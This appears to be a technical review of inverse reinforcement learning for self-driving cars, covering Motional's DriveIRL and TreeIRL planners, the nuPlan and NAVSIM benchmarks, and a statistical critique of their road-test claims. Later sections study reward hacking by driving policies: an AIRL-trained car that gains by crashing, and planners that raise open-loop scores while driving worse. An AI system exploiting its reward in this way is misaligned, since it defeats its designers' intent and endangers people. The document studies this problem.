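*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transfer between countries. Their method splits driving behaviour into an "archetype" that drivers everywhere share and a set of weights for the local driving culture. They trained it on HighD, then applied it to motorway recordings from China and the United States, either unchanged or after refitting the weights to a little local data.

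They compared the time to collision (the time until two vehicles would collide at their current speeds) with that of the local drivers. The table gives the root-mean-square error in seconds over 100 random cases.

| Model | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| German model, refitted to 1.33% (China) or 2.2% (US) of the local data | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| Neural network trained on 80% of the local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |
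| Neural network trained on 30% of the local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |

The reward did not transfer without adjustment, but a small amount of local data corrected most of the error. Comparing only average speeds would not have revealed the problem, because the unadjusted model matched those of conservative, moderate and aggressive drivers in China to within 0.3 metres per second.

It is less clear whether Lu and colleagues measured culture. The German cars mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second and the others at 0 to 25, so the datasets also differ in congestion, which could explain the differences in driving. Comparing the groups in similarly congested traffic would separate the two explanations. The comparison with the neural network is also partly a comparison of methods, because the network did not use IRL.

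These errors have another weakness as evidence about safety, because the times to collision in the Chinese data cluster around 12 and 30 seconds, which is ordinary driving. A model could match both peaks and still be wrong about the few moments when a crash is two seconds away.

Other experiments transferred policies, not recovered rewards. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) transferred policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, using the same reward function in every city. Policies that had adapted to the new city did much better than unadapted ones. In *V-Max* (2025), agents trained on one of two large driving datasets outperformed the other agents on that dataset but did worse than them on the other.

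The results for intersections are more encouraging. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026) combines imitation with reinforcement learning to simulate human drivers for testing. A model trained at one intersection reproduced five characteristics of the interactions at a second intersection better than an earlier method trained at the second. One more pass over the second intersection's data brought the model's performance close to that of full training there. However, this study also measures success by resemblance to local drivers. Tran and colleagues consider the evidence for transfer across road networks limited, and Lu and colleagues' results all come from motorways, so we can't infer from them how a fitted reward would work on a city street.

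### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Fitting a reward to someone's driving makes sense for a personal car only if that is how they want to be driven. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each participant first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers through four tasks, such as changing lanes around a slow car and turning left at a light, with each task driven in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving.

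Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. Overall, the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the participants' own (p = 0.012). That test used about 60 comparisons from only 15 people, so the result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On another task, several participants had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car, and participants on average preferred a less cautious style. One of them complained about the large gap in what was actually a replay of their own driving.

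On each task, 80 to 93% of participants preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with their actual style. Asking people to describe their driving would therefore not solve the problem. Basu and colleagues caution that the simulator didn't move, which may have dulled participants' sense of speed, and that participants could only pick the best of four options.

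*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a later simulator experiment on how cars position themselves within the lane, reported partly similar results. Only some people preferred a style like their own. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to other traffic, and 20% noticed no difference between the styles. Style affected defensive drivers' ratings more than aggressive drivers' ratings.

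If these preferences hold on real roads, even a reward that fits a driver perfectly can be misspecified, because it is meant to capture what the passenger wants. The right correction seems to vary with the task, and some tasks could call for less caution, so making every fitted reward a little more cautious would not reliably fix this. Another option is to let passengers choose how the car drives. Some participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) wanted several driving modes, such as "fast" or "casual". Their choices would at least show what people want when somebody else is driving, though a popular mode is not necessarily safe.

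### What recordings contain that engineers leave out

None of this makes a hand-written reward the better choice. *V-Max* tested a hand-written reward that explicitly encouraged comfort but also rewarded higher speeds. Of the rewards compared, it produced the lowest comfort score, along with more collisions and off-road driving. Abbeel and Ng turned to demonstrations because such trade-offs are hard to set by hand.

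*Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) reviews work that infers courtesy and concern for others from human driving. Huang and colleagues found that without the term for braking forced on others, the general reward's error rose by 27%, which gives some idea of how much courtesy matters. Some of this effect may be self-interest, since a driver who makes the car behind brake hard also risks being hit by it.

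Human drivers also know things about a place that no engineer has written down. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) gives the example of a construction zone where cars are supposed to drive on the lane markings, which an automated car could learn by watching the traffic around it. Its other example is a city where everybody drives at least 20 miles per hour over the limit. A reward fitted to recorded traffic will favor the speeding as readily as the driving on lane markings, and the recordings don't indicate which of the two the engineers want.

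## One recovered reward in replay, in full simulation and on the road

A recovered reward can predict recorded drivers well and still lead to bad driving, so a stronger test is to use it to choose a real car's actions. Motional, a robotaxi developer, has done this in Las Vegas with two related planners. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues introduced DriveIRL in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They describe it as the first IRL-based planner to control a real car in heavy city traffic. Its successor, TreeIRL, followed in 2025.

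### Proposing, filtering and scoring

DriveIRL combines a trajectory scorer with a safety filter. Only the scorer, a neural network, learns from human driving. Hand-written code proposes 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the planned route, each with a constant acceleration between −5 m/s² (hard braking) and 1.5 m/s² (moderate acceleration). If the car is off-centre, each candidate curves back to the middle of the lane.

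The filter calculates what would happen if the car followed a candidate for one second and then braked at 2.5 metres per second squared, while every other vehicle braked at 3.5. It removes the candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres. Suppose the automated car and the car in front are travelling at 10 metres per second. The car in front would stop in about 14 metres. The filter also limits how quickly braking builds up, so the automated car would need about 34 metres to stop if it held its speed for the first second. Holding speed is allowed only if the gap is at least 21 metres. If another driver cuts in and leaves a gap of 10 metres, only candidates that brake at roughly 2 metres per second squared or more remain.

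Phan-Minh and colleagues call this a recursive safety guarantee, because the car always has a safe way to continue. The guarantee depends on the assumed braking rates. If the driver in front braked at 8 metres per second squared, they would stop in about 6 metres, and a gap of 21 metres would be too short unless the automated car braked harder than the filter assumes.

For each surviving candidate, the software computes the time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the largest jerk, the largest sideways acceleration, how smoothly the trajectory continues the past second of driving, and how closely it keeps to the speed limit. Some of these features depend on where other road users will go, so DriveIRL predicts the motion of cars with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. It assumes that pedestrians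 keep a constant velocity.

DriveIRL was fitted on three fifths of a set of 182,032 eleven-second scenes from Las Vegas, none with lane changes. Its network learns by maximum-entropy IRL over the list of candidate trajectories. The human's exact trajectory is not on that list, so DriveIRL discards candidates that may be unsafe and treats the one nearest the human's path as the human's choice.

Nearly 90% of the scenes are straight driving, which could drown out the rarer ones. To counter this, Phan-Minh and colleagues used a focal loss:

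loss = −(1 − P)² log P

Here P is the probability that the network gives to the target candidate. The first factor reduces a scene's weight to 0.01 when P is 0.9, but only to 0.64 when P is 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on scenes that the network gets wrong. The planner's error in right turns, measured as distance from the human's path with a penalty for heading, fell from 5.76 to 4.50.

The focal loss also weakens the preferences expressed in the recovered reward. If drivers pass a slower car two times in three, an ordinary maximum-entropy fit gives passing a probability of 0.67 and a reward 0.69 points higher than following. With the focal loss, the best fit gives passing a probability of about 0.56 and a reward only 0.26 points higher. Passing still ranks first, which is enough for a trajectory scorer. But anyone who reused this reward to train a policy, or added a hand-written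 penalty to it, would be working with preferences that are too weak.

### Removing one part at a time

Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the design in 1,000 ten-second scenes of closed-loop log replay. They counted only collisions with a vehicle in front, because replay produces false rear-end crashes. They used a small 2022 network of about 88,700 parameters and ran it without its safety filter.

| Version | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Distance from the human's path |
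|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.001 | 0.015 | 2.29 |
| No time-to-collision feature | 0.055 | 0.070 | 2.68 |
| Possibly unsafe candidates kept as targets | 0.036 | 0.049 | 2.52 |
| Human's own trajectory as the target | 0.012 | 0.029 | 2.87 |
| No perturbed starting states | 0.005 | 0.055 | 2.29 |
| No focal loss | 0.004 | 0.018 | 2.39 |

Removing the time to collision is a clear case of reward misspecification through a missing feature. The recordings and the algorithm stayed the same, yet collisions rose from about 1 scene in 1,000 to 55. The size of the increase is surprising because the network still received the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, from which it could in principle have computed much the same information. Removing those inputs instead raised collisions to only 4 scenes in 1,000. An engineer could hardly have predicted from the list of features which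 omission would matter more.

The choice of target caused a similar problem. A human may stop two metres behind a bus, while the candidate trajectory closest to the human's ends up touching it. If that candidate stays in the training data as the human's choice, the network learns to favour a collision that never happened. This is a mistake about the driver's options, like those in Freedman and colleagues' grid experiments, but it comes from replacing a good trajectory with the nearest listed one.

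The perturbed starting states address policy-induced shift by showing the network situations that the car might create by its own errors. During training, Phan-Minh and colleagues moved the car away from its recorded position by random amounts, typically about a metre, and slightly altered its heading and speed. Without these perturbations the collision rate rose to 0.005, but that is five collisions instead of one, and two equally safe versions would differ by this much about a fifth of the time. The rise in tailgating, from 0.015 to 0.055, is better evidence that the perturbations help. The average distance from the human's path did not change, so a test of resemblance to human driving would have missed the problem.

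On a separate set of 3,000 scenes, adding the safety filter cut the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and tailgating from 0.017 to 0.006. Comfort and progress scores fell slightly.

### A short drive on the Strip

Motional then tested DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip, with a safety driver on board. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only in places where that was required anyway, such as a construction zone.

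Driving 6.9 miles is too little to show that the filter worked. At a rate of two takeovers per 8.8 miles, the expected number over that distance is 1.6, and the chance of seeing none is about 21%.

### The nuPlan benchmark

Motional staff also built nuPlan, the simulator in which they later compared DriveIRL with its successor. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced the simulator because public benchmarks tested short-term forecasts of other road users' movements and did not let a planner's decisions affect what happened next. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the finished version, which includes 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The data exclude night driving and heavy rain, which would have made the automatic labels less reliable.

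nuPlan scores planners in open loop, in closed loop with log replay, and in closed loop with reactive traffic. The reactive cars follow the IDM along the centre of their lanes, while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. The closed-loop score is a weighted average for time to collision, progress, speed and comfort, multiplied by factors for serious faults. A car that does everything well except ride comfortably scores 14/16, or 0.875. A serious at-fault collision reduces the score to zero.

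Good open-loop scores did not carry over to closed-loop driving. UrbanDriver, a neural network that Karnchanachari and colleagues trained to imitate human trajectories, scored 0.90 in open loop but 0.68 in closed-loop replay. A planner that just followed the IDM scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 in replay.

Planner rankings in reactive traffic depend on how the traffic reacts, so they do not settle which planner is better. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simulator's rule-based cars with cars controlled by a learned model. Recorded human driving scored 94 out of 100 among the learned cars, compared with 76 among the rule-based cars, which often failed to make room. On a set of hard scenes, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed beat a learned one called PlanTF by 75 to 60 among the rule-based cars, but PlanTF won by 73 to 67 among the learned cars.

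### Better candidates from a tree search

DriveIRL generated its candidate trajectories with a fixed procedure. Most of them braked or accelerated too much for the scene, and sometimes none were suitable, so even a perfect reward could not have led to a good choice. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced this procedure with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in a simple model of the road and mostly explores the promising ones.

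The car plans eight seconds ahead in half-second steps and has five choices of jerk at each step, which gives 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible sequences. In each of 400 rounds, the search follows promising or little-tried actions to a new state, estimates the rest of the drive by assuming the car follows the IDM, and updates the estimated value of every action along the way. It then turns 100 of the most-explored branches into full trajectories, and the recovered reward ranks them. Generating the candidates takes about 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

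TreeIRL therefore uses two rewards, and engineers wrote the one that guides the search. That reward subtracts 10 × 5² = 250 points for hitting the car ahead at a closing speed of 5 metres per second, and 0.5 points per step for driving 5 metres per second below the speed limit. The recovered reward is used to choose only among trajectories that did well in this search. Tomov and colleagues say that the search mainly handles safety and progress and the scorer mainly handles comfort, although the search also helped with comfort and the scorer with safety and progress.

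### The same planners in four tests

Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with DriveIRL, with DriveIRL plus its safety filter (DriveIRL-Safe), and with tree search alone, which follows its own top trajectory without using the recovered reward. They used a newer version of DriveIRL than the one from 2022, with a learned model for predicting other road users.

| Test and measure | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
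|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, 7,051 scenes: at-fault collisions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hard cut-ins, 134 scenes: at-fault collisions | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Full-stack simulation, 717 scenes: front collisions | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Full-stack simulation, 717 scenes: red lights run | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Road: miles driven autonomously | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
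| Road: miles per safety takeover | 1.43 | 6.76 | 7.68 | 17.89 |

The tie in nuPlan is partly due to rounding. In 7,051 scenes, a rate of 0.01 could mean from 36 to 105 collisions, so one planner might have crashed almost three times as often as another. The planners also had few chances to differ, since 48% of the scenes were ordinary driving and the car was standing still in another 18%.

A rate of 0.01 collisions per 20-second scene also doesn't mean that the planners were equally safe in any useful sense. It amounts to one collision every 33 minutes. Replay inflates this figure, because a recorded driver who cuts in never backs off when the automated car is too close. But a test in which every good planner crashes about twice an hour is mainly useful for rejecting bad ones, which is also how Tomov and colleagues use it.

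The differences appear in the hard cut-ins, where another car suddenly pulls in close ahead. DriveIRL crashed in about 46 of the 134 scenes and TreeIRL in about 25. These scenes are part of everyday traffic in Las Vegas, but they make up only about 2% of the nuPlan set, so they barely affect an average over the whole set.

The full-stack simulator runs all of the car's software with realistic vehicle physics, on difficult scenes that engineers picked by hand. It also replays the other road users. In this simulator, DriveIRL ran red lights more often than TreeIRL, but front collisions differed only slightly, at 0.05 for DriveIRL and 0.03 for TreeIRL. On the road, DriveIRL needed 12.5 times as many takeovers per mile as TreeIRL.

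Resemblance to human driving was a poor predictor of these results. In nuPlan, DriveIRL stayed closer to the human's trajectory than any other planner, with an average error of 3.53 metres against 3.75 for TreeIRL, but it had by far the worst record on the road.

### What the scorer and the filter each add

Comparing TreeIRL with tree search alone gives the most direct evidence about the recovered reward, because both use the same search and smoothing software. With the scorer, the distance between safety takeovers rose from 7.68 to 17.89 miles, and the distance between reports of jerky driving from 2.83 to 13.42 miles. Each planner had 15 safety takeovers, TreeIRL in 268.4 miles and tree search alone in 115.8. If takeovers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only a few times in a hundred. The recovered reward probably improved the driving, at least when choosing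 among candidates that a hand-written reward had already screened.

Comparing DriveIRL with DriveIRL-Safe isolates the filter's effect in the same way. The filter raised the distance between safety takeovers from 1.43 to 6.76 miles, a much firmer result than the 2022 trial could give. But with the filter, test staff reported slow driving every 2.84 miles instead of every 5.85, and discomfort every 1.05 miles instead of every 1.74. In the simulations, the filtered car stopped too early and too abruptly. The earlier example with a 10-metre gap suggests that this happens because, after a cut-in, the filter can leave the scorer only hard-braking candidates to choose from.

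### Is it two orders of magnitude?

Tomov and colleagues write that TreeIRL was about two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) safer on the road than DriveIRL. Dividing the miles driven by the published rates gives the number of events that claim is based on.

| Reason for takeover | DriveIRL, 64.3 miles | TreeIRL, 268.4 miles | TreeIRL's advantage in miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any safety reason | 45 | 15 | 12.5 times |
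| Vehicle ahead | 25 | 0 | more than 104 times, as published |
| Cut-in | 12 | 0 | more than 50 times, as published |
| Traffic light | 8 | 4 | 8.3 times |

Only one row reaches a factor of 100, and only when zero failures in 268.4 miles is counted as a rate below one per 268.4 miles. Safety takeovers as a whole improve by about one order of magnitude. Elsewhere Tomov and colleagues put the improvement at one to two orders of magnitude, which is closer to their data.

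The three named reasons account for all 45 of DriveIRL's safety takeovers but only 4 of TreeIRL's 15. In the other 11 cases, the safety driver judged TreeIRL unsafe for a reason outside the published categories. Those cases may matter more than the two zeros for anyone deciding whether TreeIRL is ready.

Tomov and colleagues also write that the road results overwhelmingly favour TreeIRL across all metrics, but their table contains exceptions. For example, a classifier that detects uncomfortable braking from the car's motion registered mild discomfort once in 64.3 miles with DriveIRL and about once every 16 miles with TreeIRL.

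### What else differed on the road

The planners ran with different smoothing software, which turns a planned trajectory into one that the car can follow. DriveIRL used Lab2Car, which took 60 milliseconds in a typical cycle and more than 200 in the slowest 1% of cycles. At 15 metres per second, the car travels three metres in 200 milliseconds. TreeIRL used a simpler and much faster smoother. Motional had tried both smoothers with DriveIRL and with tree search and kept the better one for each, which is a fair way to compare the planners. But a slow reaction to a cut-in may have come partly from the smoothing, not only from the recovered reward.

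The two scorers also learned from different targets. For TreeIRL, Tomov and colleagues gave more weight to the first moments of each trajectory and five times as much weight to speed errors. DriveIRL and TreeIRL therefore differ in their candidates, training target and smoothing, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one. To attribute DriveIRL's 45 takeovers to a cause, an engineer would have to check each one to see whether the list contained a safe candidate, whether the scorer ranked it too low, and whether the car followed the chosen trajectory.

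Takeovers are also subjective. Tomov and colleagues re-simulated them and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. They argue that takeovers are still a good measure because they reflect how safe passengers would feel. But a car that brakes smoothly may reassure the safety driver without being any less likely to crash, so part of the scorer's apparent safety benefit could be its comfort benefit counted twice. A driver who has just had to intervene every mile or two may also become quicker to intervene.

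Motional designed the planners, picked the simulation scenes, employed the people who judged the driving and published the results. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the company did report figures unflattering to TreeIRL, such as more time above the speed limit than any of the other three planners in full-stack simulation. But Tomov and colleagues do not report keeping the safety drivers unaware of which planner was in control, a precaution an independent evaluator could have taken.

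Short simulations may explain some of the gap between replay and road. Tomov and colleagues limited the nuPlan runs to 20 seconds because replayed traffic becomes less realistic as the automated car departs from the recording. The limit also gives the car's errors less time to compound. Errors can compound for longer on the road, where the car isn't returned to the human's path every 20 seconds, although takeovers interrupt some of them.

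TreeIRL controls only the car's speed along the centre of its lane. It cannot overtake or change lanes, where a wrong trade-off between delay and risk could do the most harm. The road tests were also confined to a single metropolitan area. When Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver only on Las Vegas data, its closed-loop replay score was 0.57 there, 0.49 in Boston, 0.39 in Pittsburgh and 0.23 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. UrbanDriver copies trajectories and has no recovered reward, so TreeIRL might cope better or worse with such an environment shift.

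### Zero failures in 268.4 miles

In 268.4 miles, TreeIRL never needed a takeover to avoid hitting a vehicle it was following. If such failures occur at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none over that distance is e^(−268.4λ). This falls to 5% when 268.4λ is about 3, so λ is about 0.011. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one failure every 89 miles.

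This is the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

The same limit of one per 89 miles applies to TreeIRL's cut-in failures. With this limit instead of the published figure, TreeIRL's advantage over DriveIRL falls from more than 104 times to about 35 for following, and from more than 50 times to about 17 for cut-ins. Both are still large. Tree search alone also had no cut-in failures, in 115.8 miles, which is compatible with one every 39 miles. The published cut-in entries for TreeIRL and tree search alone, ">268.4" and ">115.8", differ only because TreeIRL drove farther, so they don't show that it handles cut-ins more than twice as well.

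The safety driver intervenes before a following-distance failure becomes a crash, and crashes are far too rare to measure in a road test this short. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* gives a US rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles of human driving. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an automated car crashes no more often than that would take about 1.6 million miles without a crash, roughly 5,900 times as far as TreeIRL drove. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the equivalent figure for deaths is 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour.

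These calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. If Motional retrained the scorer or took the car to another city, it could count the 268.4 miles towards the new total only by showing that the change had not made failures more likely.

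## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a learned reward

Motional used its recovered reward only to rank screened candidates. When reinforcement learning instead trains a policy on a reward, it tends to find situations where the reward is wrong. The policy then gains a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

Much of the evidence from driving concerns rewards that were not recovered from demonstrations. Many engineers train on a formula score, which a benchmark computes from quantities such as collisions and progress. Others train on a score-trained reward model, a network fitted to such scores or to human ratings. An engineer can find a formula's omissions by reading it. A score-trained model copies those omissions and adds prediction errors. The faults of a recovered reward come from the recordings and the behavioural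 model.

Experiments on scores can't show how often a policy would exploit a recovered reward, but they do show how a training algorithm responds to a fault in one. Some faults can also occur wherever the reward came from, such as judging a whole plan when the car carries out only its beginning.

### Crashing to stop the penalties

AIRL, the adversarial method, recovers a reward and trains its policy on log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that a step is human. The discriminator can usually tell simulated driving from human driving, so D is mostly below one half and the reward is negative on average. In many simulators a collision ends the episode, so a car that crashes collects no more negative rewards and can end with a higher total than one that keeps driving.

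Suppose the simulator takes five steps a second, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and the discriminator output D is 0.27 on an ordinary step, which gives a reward of about −1. Ten seconds of driving then has a discounted return of −18.5. A car that crashes at the end of the first second gets a higher return, −7.5, even if D is only 0.01 on the crash step, which gives that step a reward of −4.6.

The simplest fix is to add a positive constant to every reward. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues used a constant of 5 in earlier work, as they report in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025).

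| Reward on an ordinary step | Constant added | Total if the car crashes after 1 second | Total if it drives for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | None | −7.5 | −18.5 |
| −1 | 5 | 15 | 74 |
| −5.3 | 5 | −2.6 | −5.4 |

The bottom row uses a sharper discriminator, with D at 0.005 on an ordinary step and 0.001 for the crash. The constant is now too small, and crashing again gives a higher return than continuing to drive, so improving the discriminator can make the driving policy worse.

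Konstantinidis and colleagues replaced the constant with an offset that they recalculate in every round of training:

offset = target − average reward in this round

With a target of 9, the offset is about 10 when the average reward is −1 and about 14 when it is −5.3, so driving on is worth roughly 9 points a step in both cases.

They call this a form of reward shaping, but unlike potential-based shaping, it changes which behaviour is best. With γ = 0.95, adding 5 points at each step is the same as giving every drive 100 points at the start and taking 100 away when it ends. The offset is in effect a crash penalty whose size an engineer chose, just as Huang and colleagues chose their collision weight by hand. In a simulator where reaching the destination also ended the episode, the same offset would reward a car for delaying its arrival.

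When Konstantinidis and colleagues switched the same model from the constant to the adaptive offset, the share of vehicles that collided fell from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. But on the second dataset, the average distance from the human's final position rose from 8.5 to 9.1 metres. These results are averages over seven training runs, using ten-second simulations. The test used models of road users for a traffic simulator, not a planner for a real car.

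This comparison does not show that the improvement came from adapting the offset, because a larger constant might have worked as well. With a negative average reward, the constant of 5 leaves less than 5 points a step, whereas the adaptive versions had targets of 9 and 33. Konstantinidis and colleagues also tried targets from 1 to 39. Higher targets generally made the models more robust, but beyond a certain point, which was 9 on the first dataset, the driving became less like the recordings.

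### A score for one complete plan

Many recent planners train on the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which comes from a benchmark called NAVSIM. The planner produces one four-second plan, a simulated car follows it in log replay, and a formula scores the result. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give its terms and weights:

PDMS = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

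Each term lies between 0 and 1. A plan that scores 0.8 for progress and 1 on every other term gets 11/12, or about 0.92, while an at-fault collision with another road user makes the whole score zero. The test counts as open-loop because the planner never replans from where the car ends up.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), the same group from Toyota and the University of North Texas, then measured how training on such a score affects driving. They adapted a publicly released planner to a new car and city with 51 minutes of ordinary human driving. They first trained it to imitate the driver, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that scored each complete plan by an extended PDMS, including terms for traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrian crossings.

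The closed-loop test used 90 four-second events on streets held out of training. A generative model rendered the front camera's view from the car's current position, and the planner replanned every 0.53 seconds. An event counted as a success if the car did not cause a collision, leave the road, break a traffic rule or stall.

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions | Rule violations | Stalls |
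|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released planner) | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then reward for the whole plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then reward for executed driving | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| The same with a human anchor (HA-RL) | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Training on whole plans produced the best open-loop score but the worst driving, with the most collisions. An engineer who looked only at open-loop scores would have released that planner.

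The fall in success from 82.2% to 78.1% is small, amounting to about four of only 90 events. The rise in collisions, from 4 events to an average of 11 across three training runs, is more convincing. The results were also more convincing when Zhu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained the released planner directly on the whole-plan reward. Success fell to 62.6% and collisions rose to 24.8%.

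### A small speed bias, repeated

To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues held the camera images fixed, varied the speed they reported to the planner, and compared each reported speed with the speed at the start of the resulting plan. The released planner's plans started 0.18 metres per second faster than the reported speed. The difference was 0.64 metres per second after imitation and 0.70 after training on whole plans.

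Such a bias hardly affects the score of a single plan. Zhu and colleagues took 300 recorded human trajectories and made the first segment of each 1 metre per second faster, without changing the path or the later speeds. The score changed by less than 0.001 on average.

On the road, the car drives only the first segment of each plan. The next plan starts from the higher speed and adds the bias again. If every plan adds 0.70 metres per second, then after seven plans, or 3.7 seconds, the car is going 4.9 metres per second too fast and is about 10 metres too far ahead. With the released planner's bias of 0.18 metres per second, it would be going 1.3 metres per second too fast and be under 3 metres too far ahead. An open-loop test cannot detect this compounding error.

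Imitation had already created most of the bias, and its further rise from 0.64 to 0.70 looks too small to fully explain the increase in collisions from 7.8% to 12.2%. The measurements do show that the whole-plan reward gave the algorithm almost no incentive to remove the bias. Most of the gain in open-loop score came from the comfort term, so gentler and later braking may explain part of the increase in collisions, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

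### Rewarding the driving instead of the plan

Executing a plan changes two of the planner's inputs, the camera image and the ego state (the car's motion, including its speed). Zhu and colleagues separated these two changes by starting from the same imitation-trained planner and varying what happened after each plan during reinforcement learning.

With the whole-plan reward, the plan had no effect on later inputs, and success was 78.1%. A second version scored the executed drive, updating the ego state to match the car's motion but keeping the recorded camera images, and success rose to 94.4%. A third version also redrew the images with a generative model, and success was 93.0%. Updating the ego state was therefore enough to recover the benefit of full closed-loop training, at least over a few seconds, while the car stays close enough to its recorded position for the old images to be roughly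 right. It also took much less computing, at 0.9 seconds per simulated drive instead of 17.

The full method, Human-Anchored Reinforcement Learning (HA-RL), adds a comparison with human drivers:

reward = score of the executed drive × (0.5 + 0.5 × human term)

The human term is 1 if the change of speed in the first segment is within the range seen in human driving under similar conditions, or no more than 1 metre per second outside it. The term falls to 0 over the next metre per second, and it is also 0 if the segment causes a collision or leaves the road. For example, if people in some situation change speed by between −0.5 and +0.5 metres per second, a change of +2 is 1.5 outside the range, so the human term is 0.5 and the plan keeps 75% of its reward.

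In that example, a bias of 0.70 would receive the maximum score because the tolerance is wider than the bias. The anchor alone could not have corrected it. Consistent with this, adding the anchor raised success from 94.4% to 95.2%, a gain of less than one event in 90. Nearly all of the improvement came from scoring what the car did. After HA-RL, the bias was −0.07 metres per second.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their low-compute simulated drives predict closed-loop results. They compared the released planner with two others trained on whole-plan rewards, using the events where the closed-loop outcomes differed. The simulated-drive score identified the better planner in 73% of these events in one comparison and 69% in the other. The whole-plan score did so in 43% and 49%, no better than chance.

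The 95.2% figure is not a success rate for ordinary traffic, because all the events come from one drive and half were situations in which the released planner had failed an open-loop test. The simulation used log replay for other road users. The closed-loop test also counted much the same faults as the reward, so it would have missed any fault that both left out. Training on whole plans does not always make driving worse. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM data, success rose from 88.3% after imitation to 89.6% with the whole-plan reward and 90.9% with HA-RL.

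Trajectory scorers fitted by IRL have the same weak point, because they also rank plans several seconds long when the car drives only the start of each. TreeIRL's training gave extra weight to the first moments of a plan and to speed errors, which should make its scorer more sensitive to this kind of bias, but Tomov and colleagues reported no test of this.

### Braking that is always half a second away

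The group's other paper, *When the Score Becomes the Target*, contains a more extreme case. Zhu and colleagues tested planners on 288 difficult scenes before and after reinforcement learning, replanning every half second. They ran each planner two ways. In the first, a simulated controller and vehicle model tracked the plan, smoothing out abrupt movements. In the second, called playback, the simulator placed the car at each planned position.

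| Planner | PDMS with controller, before and after | PDMS with playback, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

For ReCogDrive-2B and Qwen-Drive, the same training appears to greatly improve or greatly worsen performance, depending on how the simulator moves the car. One method, playback, ignores vehicle physics, so low scores under it do not predict crashes on the road. But a gain that disappears when the controller changes is a poor basis for releasing a planner on a different car.

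In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the plans from the trained Qwen-Drive included slowing down, but the next plan usually cancelled the slowdown. In 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment. Across all scenes, the increase averaged 2.2 metres per second. Individual plans looked cautious, yet the car kept going too fast and often left the road.

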